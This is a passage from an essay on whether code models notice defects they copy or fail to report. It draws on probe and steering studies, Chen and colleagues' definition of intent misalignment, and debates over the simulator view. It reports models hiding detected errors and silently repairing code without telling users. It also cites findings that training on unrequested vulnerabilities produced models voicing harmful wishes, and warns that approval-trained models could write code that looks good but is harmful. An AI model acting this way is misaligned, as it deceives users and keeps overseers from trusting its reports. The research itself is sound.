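*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether models register defects they don't report. Wiryadi trained probes on vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. In five openly available models, the probe gave the vulnerable function a higher risk score than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. But when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each function, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

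The behavioural test would classify most of these defects as ones the models couldn't recognise. The probe results suggest that the models could recognise some of them, but the signal is weak. A probe that recognised 28% of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 64%. Much of the information missing from the models' answers was also available without a probe, in the probability that each model assigned to "yes". Wiryadi compared this probability for the two functions in each pair, after the model had reasoned step by step. The probe ranked the functions more accurately than this comparison did in all five models, but the difference was significant in only one. In many cases, the probability of "yes" may have risen slightly without changing the model's answer.

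The models were answering a question about security, so the study doesn't show what their activations would contain when they write something else.

A probe may also find a signal that the model does not use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on math solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The probe scored a wrong solution as more suspect than a right one about 95% of the time. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions, almost as high as the 4.87 for right ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

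Much of that 95% probably reflects the difficulty of the problems. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong ones still scored higher on average, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, a wrong attempt would outscore a right one only about 65% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem gave a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

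Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct errors. Steering changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Blending in activations from a correct attempt reduced the small model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because its output became incoherent. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects errors without affecting them. The failed blending is weak evidence for that claim, since an intervention that disrupts the whole computation can't show which parts of it the model was using.

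Steering worked better for security. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of several weakness types. While the model wrote, they added a correction whenever a probe classified the current activations as vulnerable. This raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of secure code by 8.9% and slightly improved its HumanEval score, although models of this kind did little better than chance when asked whether code was vulnerable. The directions can therefore influence the code, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

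### Linking the signal to what the model writes

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues recorded internal signals for mutants and their originals, which is half of the experiment needed here. The other half is to have the model write new code after reading each program, and to check whether the signal differs between defects that it flags and defects that it reproduces. The experiment could work like this:

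1. Train a probe on mutants and originals from one set of programs, and use different programs for the test.
2. Give the model a test program such as the defective `sum_first`, ask for `mean_first`, and record the probe's score. Do the same with the matched control.
3. Subtract the control's score from the defective version's to isolate the effect of the defect.
4. Sort the defects by whether the model flagged, silently fixed, built on or reproduced them, and compare the differences.

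In these invented results, the percentages show how often the probe gives the defective version a higher score than its control.

| What the model did | If it registers only the defects it flags | If it also registers defects it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the defect | 85% | 85% |
| Reproduced the defect | 50% | 85% |

Probe accuracy near 50% on reproduced defects would suggest that the model didn't register them, though a better probe might find a signal. Accuracy near 85% would mean that the model's activations contained information about the defect while it copied the faulty code. The copying heads described earlier could explain why it copied the code anyway, since they repeat a pattern whether or not it is correct.

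In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the request comes after `sum_first`, the activations for the loop are therefore the same whether the user asks for `mean_first` or for a list of bugs. To test whether the task changes how the model processes the loop, the experimenter has to put the request first. It would also help to record activations while the model writes its own loop, because the prompt's activations can't explain why the model flags the defect in one run but not in another with the same prompt.

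The experimenter should also check that the probe responds to errors and not just to unusual code. Equivalent mutants, such as the harmless change from `>` to `>=` described earlier, can test this. If the probe scores them as high as real defects, it isn't detecting errors. The experimenter can also test whether the probe predicts the model's flags better than the probability the model assigned to the altered token does.

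Finally, steering could test whether the signal affects what the model reports. The experimenter would strengthen the signal where the model reproduced the defect and weaken it where the model flagged one, using a random direction of the same size for comparison. Matched controls with correct code are essential, because Claude 3 Sonnet invented an error in correct code when researchers turned up its code error feature. If strengthening the signal produced as many complaints about the correct `sum_first` as about the defective one, it would only have made the model more likely to complain. If flags increased mainly for the defective version, that would show that the model can use the signal to report a defect, even though it normally doesn't.

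## Does reproducing a defect show that a model matches context instead of pursuing correctness?

Chen and colleagues called Codex's behaviour misalignment because they wanted to separate a model that can't do what the user wants from one that can but doesn't. By their definition, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both

- of outputting A instead, and
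- of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" of a task, even one it doesn't normally do, if a better prompt, a little fine-tuning or a change to its internals can draw out an ability it already has. It also counts if it can do some other task that requires this one. Chen and colleagues meant these as sufficient conditions for misalignment, not a complete account, and they concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

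In the Codex experiment, A was correct code and B was buggy code. Codex wrote correct code more often after good examples, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that it was capable of A. They had also told Codex to write correct code, and they argued that it could tell the two situations apart by assuming that someone could easily fine-tune it to detect such an instruction.

### Applying the definition to a planted defect

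Suppose a model reads the defective `sum_first` and writes `mean_first` with its own loop over `range(n - 1)`.

| Condition | Evidence that would meet it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The user prefers A, a correct `mean_first` | The docstring specifies the first n values | The user wants results that agree with `sum_first` as it stands |
| The model outputs B, the short loop | The function still returns 2.5 after someone repairs `sum_first` | The model only called `sum_first` |
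| The model is capable of A | It writes the correct loop after a hint, with the defective code still in the prompt | It writes the correct loop only when the defect is gone |
| The model can tell the situations apart | It writes the correct loop when told to follow the docstring, and the short one when told to match existing results | It writes the same loop for both requests |

The capability test in the table is stricter than the one for Codex. A matched control shows only that the model can write `mean_first` after reading correct code. Codex might still have failed because buggy prompts were unfamiliar and confused it, which would make its failure a lack of robustness. This was Chen and colleagues' main worry about their result. They doubted this explanation because poor code is common on GitHub, but a hint tests it more directly. If the model writes correct code once the prompt adds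 "`sum_first` stops one value early", the defective text hasn't made it unable to do so. Codex got a vaguer prompt, an instruction to write correct code, which helped only a little, so its results don't fully rule out the robustness explanation.

The kind of mistake a model makes also helps distinguish copying from confusion. A model confused by strange input should make many kinds of mistakes, and it should also do worse when given correct code that looks equally strange. If it repeats the planted defect and nothing else gets worse, confusion is a poor explanation. For example, in the web applications that Sun and colleagues studied, insecure neighbouring code mainly added weaknesses of its own type.

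Beth Barnes's *Call for Research on Evaluating Alignment* (2021) proposed another way to establish what a model can do. If the probabilities a model assigns to code give a good signal of which lines have bugs, Barnes wrote, researchers should conclude that the model often "knows" that something is a bug. Dinh and colleagues later used such probabilities to locate most altered operators. But this signal shows only that the model can recognise the defect, not that it can identify which users want the defect gone.

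A commenter on Barnes's post pointed out a gap in the definition. Users prefer working code if all else is equal, but they also want code that is short, clear and elegant, so a model that fails on one of these hasn't necessarily failed the user. Another participant agreed but didn't expect this to change many conclusions. Mutants largely avoid the problem. The correct loop and the defective one differ by four characters, and the defective one is no shorter or clearer, so the user loses nothing by getting the correct one.

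The definition can also cover a model that writes correct code but doesn't report the defect in its context. Suppose A is a correct `mean_first` with a warning about `sum_first`, and B is the same function without the warning. If the user would want the warning, and the model can find the defect and tell when users want such warnings, then producing B meets the definition, just as copying the loop does.

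### Is continuing buggy code misalignment?

When Rohin Shah summarised the Codex results in 2021, he added that they captured what he expected of dangerous AI systems, which will "know" how to do what people want but won't be "motivated" to do it. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this assumed more agency than the evidence supported. He saw a model like GPT-3 as more like a simulator of the processes that produce text. If such a model continues buggy code with more bugs, he argued, "this is not misalignment, this is intended behavior", because it was trained to find the most probable continuation, not to work out what the user meant.

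Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its developers had trained it for. Researchers call it misalignment when agents exploit a badly specified reward, even though those agents are also doing what their training rewarded. The word "know" doesn't imply a goal either, since it is reasonable to say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns. He used "not motivated" to mean only that the model had no motive to help, not that it had a different motive.

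Shimi then suggested that the label felt wrong because the result was so obvious. Anyone who understands that Codex predicts the most probable next token would expect it to complete buggy code with buggy code, whereas the usual examples of exploited rewards surprise people. Shah answered that a failure can be obvious and still be misalignment.

The main writer of the relevant appendix in the Codex paper then asked Shimi whether its language had the same fault. Shimi read it and was satisfied, because it used "capable" to mean that some prompt gets the model to do the task and "chooses" to mean whatever the model actually returns. He added that Shah had changed his mind about the word, and that misalignment was the right term.

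They left open whether larger models would become agents or remain simulators. Shimi thought that remaining simulators would offer some safety, because a user can change the prompt to redirect a model that has no motives of its own.

I think Shah was right about the word, but winning that argument settles less than it seems to.

The definition refers only to what the model outputs and what it could have output. A text predictor with no goals can meet it, and so can an agent that aims to write correct code but follows a pattern instead, so meeting the definition doesn't explain why the model copied the loop.

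### The simulator view

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) develops a view like Shimi's at length. It argues that prediction trains a model to be realistic, not correct, so the model should predict people faithfully "even when they are likely to be wrong". Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that such a model can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor therefore isn't limited to predicting better programmers. A strong model given `sum_first` could use its ability to predict what a careless programmer would write next.

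Most people now use models that have been trained further after pretraining. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that a model rewarded for good answers still simulates a character, but always the same one, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the model behaves with users. They are unsure how complete this explanation is.

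If the simulator view is right, the same model should copy more planted defects in autocompletion than in chat. In autocompletion, the model is continuing the programmer's own file, so a realistic continuation includes the programmer's faults. In chat, it is predicting code written by the Assistant, which has no reason to share those faults.

Marks and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error in a story. If a character states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Likewise, a model that writes `range(n - 1)` may be predicting a mistake it could have avoided, or may have failed to detect the mistake.

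An experimenter could look for the difference by changing a comment at the top of the file to name either a first-year student or an expert as the author. A model that simulates the author should write more defects in the student's file. A model that aims for a correct `mean_first` should copy fewer there, because it has a reason to check the student's code more carefully. If the comment makes no difference, the model may have missed the defect in both files, or it may ignore such comments.

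### Other reasons for the same output

A copied or unreported defect has at least five other possible explanations, and each predicts a different result when the experimenter changes something.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if it is right | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to do better | Add a hint that names the defect | It still writes the short loop | It writes the correct loop |
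| It reads the defect as intended | Have it write a specification of `sum_first` first | The specification covers n − 1 values | The specification covers n values, but the new loop still stops early |
| It respects the project's conventions | State that docstrings take precedence over existing code | Copying largely stops | Copying continues |
| It is staying within the request | Invite it to change or mention other code | It repairs or flags many more defects | It stays silent |
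| It recalls the defect from training | Use the matched control | The defect is just as common after correct code | The defect appears mainly after defective code |

Passing a quiz about off-by-one errors wouldn't show that a model can avoid them in its own code. Wu and colleagues describe a "knowledge–actuation gap" in security, in which models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply much of it when writing code that must work and resist attack. A test of ability should therefore use the same programming task. Sometimes the output itself shows that the model recognized the weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote insecure code and added a comment that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". Because that comment also flags the weakness to the reader, these cases don't count as silent.

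Whether models mistake a defect for intended behaviour depends on the model and the task. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write formal specifications for 50 C programs that tested conflicts between what code does and what its programmer meant. The prompt asked for annotations that "describe the functional behavior of the program", which a model could easily take as a request to describe the bug. Yet DeepSeek-R1 almost always found the bug and specified the intended behaviour, even without other context. The researchers could also steer it towards specifying the buggy or the intended behaviour by changing the prompt.

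However, many of the programs were textbook exercises such as binary search, and a model can recall what binary search should do. It has less information about what a function written for one project should do. The result is also hard to reconcile with the tests that Zhao and colleagues collected, many of which accepted a bug as correct. Perhaps a model infers the intended behaviour when asked to state it, but follows the code when asked to predict a return value. Asking for a specification before the `mean_first` task might then change the behaviour being measured, so the experimenter should also run the task without that step.

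The evidence on conventions is more surprising because it shows agents overriding the surrounding code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects in which the project's instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file included an extra instruction to follow the existing code in such conflicts and to report them.

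| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the instruction file or the code | 90.1% file, 4.2% code | 91.4% code |
| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

One sentence reversed these agents' choices while the code stayed the same, so they weren't simply continuing the pattern of the surrounding code. Xu and Wu attribute this to training that ranks instructions above tool output, including the contents of files the agent reads. Their results fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because they never tested the same rule placed in tool output.

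In `sum_first`, the docstring and the loop appear together, so such a ranking doesn't determine which takes priority. An experimenter could move the docstring's content into the instruction file, with a line such as "n counts every value, including the nth". If the agent then stops copying the defect, it had been treating the loop as a convention that a clear instruction could override. If it still copies the defect, respect for conventions is a weak explanation.

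Nobody had asked for Claude Code's 79 reports, so a general reluctance to report discrepancies doesn't explain why agents fail to mention planted defects, at least in this agent. But a rule that contradicts every module is easier to spot than one short loop, and the agent had to choose between the rule and the modules to do its work.

A model may leave `sum_first` alone, and perhaps not mention the defect, because it is staying within the request. That doesn't explain why it would write a new faulty loop in `mean_first`, the function the user asked for. Staying within the request is therefore an alternative explanation only when the model stays silent about the defect or builds on it.

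A model can also reproduce a defect it recalls from training, even when the context contains none. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment that put Copilot in situations where human developers had once introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot wrote the original vulnerability more often than the repaired version, but made such mistakes less consistently than people do. Using the matched control with both rare and common defects separates recall from copying the context.

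### When matching the context is correct

Good engineers also match their context. If a project stores money in whole cents, a new function that uses cents is both conventional and correct. If every caller of `sum_first` passes n + 1 to make up for the value it leaves out, a `mean_first` that treats n the same way may be what the project needs. The code is evidence of what the user wants, and a model that ignored it would often be wrong.

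Tests in the prompt are an example of context that helps. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five models on 148 hard programming tasks. Without tests in the prompt, pass@1 ranged from 15.5% to 24.4%. With all the tests in the prompt, it ranged from 37.2% to 54.7%, including when the models were told not to use them. The researchers see a conflict between this instruction and pretraining, which teaches models to exploit every signal. But using the tests would also help a model that pursues correctness. The experiment therefore shows that a ban doesn't remove the influence of the context, but it can't show whether the models used the tests because they exploit every signal or because they pursue correctness.

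Matching the context and pursuing correctness call for different code only when something in the context shows that the pattern is wrong. Even then, the model can copy the names, layout and loop of `sum_first` and still write `range(n)`. The experimenter should therefore also add a harmless quirk to the existing functions, such as an unusual name for the loop variable, and score it separately from the defect. A model that copies the quirk but not the defect is doing what a good engineer would do, while one that copies both equally often is following the text without regard to whether the code works.

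Most models will probably fall somewhere in between, so it is more useful to measure what the copying responds to. Suppose the experimenter varies the number of sibling functions with the defect, k, and the number of clear statements of the intended behaviour, m, such as docstrings and worked examples. A simple model of the probability p of copying is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta k - \gamma m.$$

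The ratio γ/β is the number of faulty siblings that one clear statement outweighs. For example, if β is 0.4 and γ is 1.6, one statement outweighs four faulty siblings. A model that only continues patterns would have a γ near zero, while one that uses the context to work out what the user needs would have a large γ. The second model's β could still be above zero, because a fourth function with the same odd loop is some evidence that the loop is deliberate.

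### What later training changes

Shimi defended Codex by arguing that it did what it was trained to do. That defence is much weaker for a model also trained to follow instructions and pass tests, because its developers, like its users, want a correct `mean_first`. There is also less reason to expect the failure, since nobody can infer from pretraining alone how often such a model copies defects.

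Chen and colleagues suggested changes of this kind in 2021. Developers could remove buggy code from the training data, or label the data by quality and ask for high quality when using the model. They could also reward the model when people, helped by automatic tests, judged its code correct and helpful. However, Chen and colleagues warned that a very capable model trained on user approval might learn to write code that looks good on inspection but does something harmful.

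Training with rewards from tests corrects only the defects that the tests can detect, and they miss many security weaknesses. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the exploits in the BaxBench benchmark succeed against around half of the programs that work correctly. Functional tests would give those programs full reward, so training on such tests does little to stop a model from continuing insecure code with more insecure code.

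Tests also give a silent fix and a flagged one the same reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, these equal rewards can even widen the gap between a common response and a rare one. Give each possible response a score whose exponential is proportional to its probability. The average update to the score of response i is then proportional to

$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R}),$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $R_i$ its reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward. Here is an invented example in which the average reward is 0.35.

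| Response | Probability | Reward | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function, no flag | 30% | 1 | +0.195 |
| Correct function with a flag | 5% | 1 | +0.033 |
| Wrong function | 65% | 0 | −0.228 |

Silent fixes are six times as common as flagged ones before the update and about seven times as common afterwards, because the more frequent response is reinforced more often. In a real model, the two responses share most of their parameters, so the ratio could move either way, but the reward doesn't favour flagging. Developers who want a model to report defects, as Anthropic wants Claude to, have to reward the report as well as the code.

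The persona selection model suggests a further risk. In experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, models trained to insert vulnerabilities nobody had asked for later expressed a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Their explanation is that training teaches a model what sort of character would give such an answer. Rewarding many silent fixes might then strengthen a character that repairs things without telling anyone. To test this, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same repairs, one with explanations to the user and one without, and compare how often each flags kinds of defects that the training didn't include.
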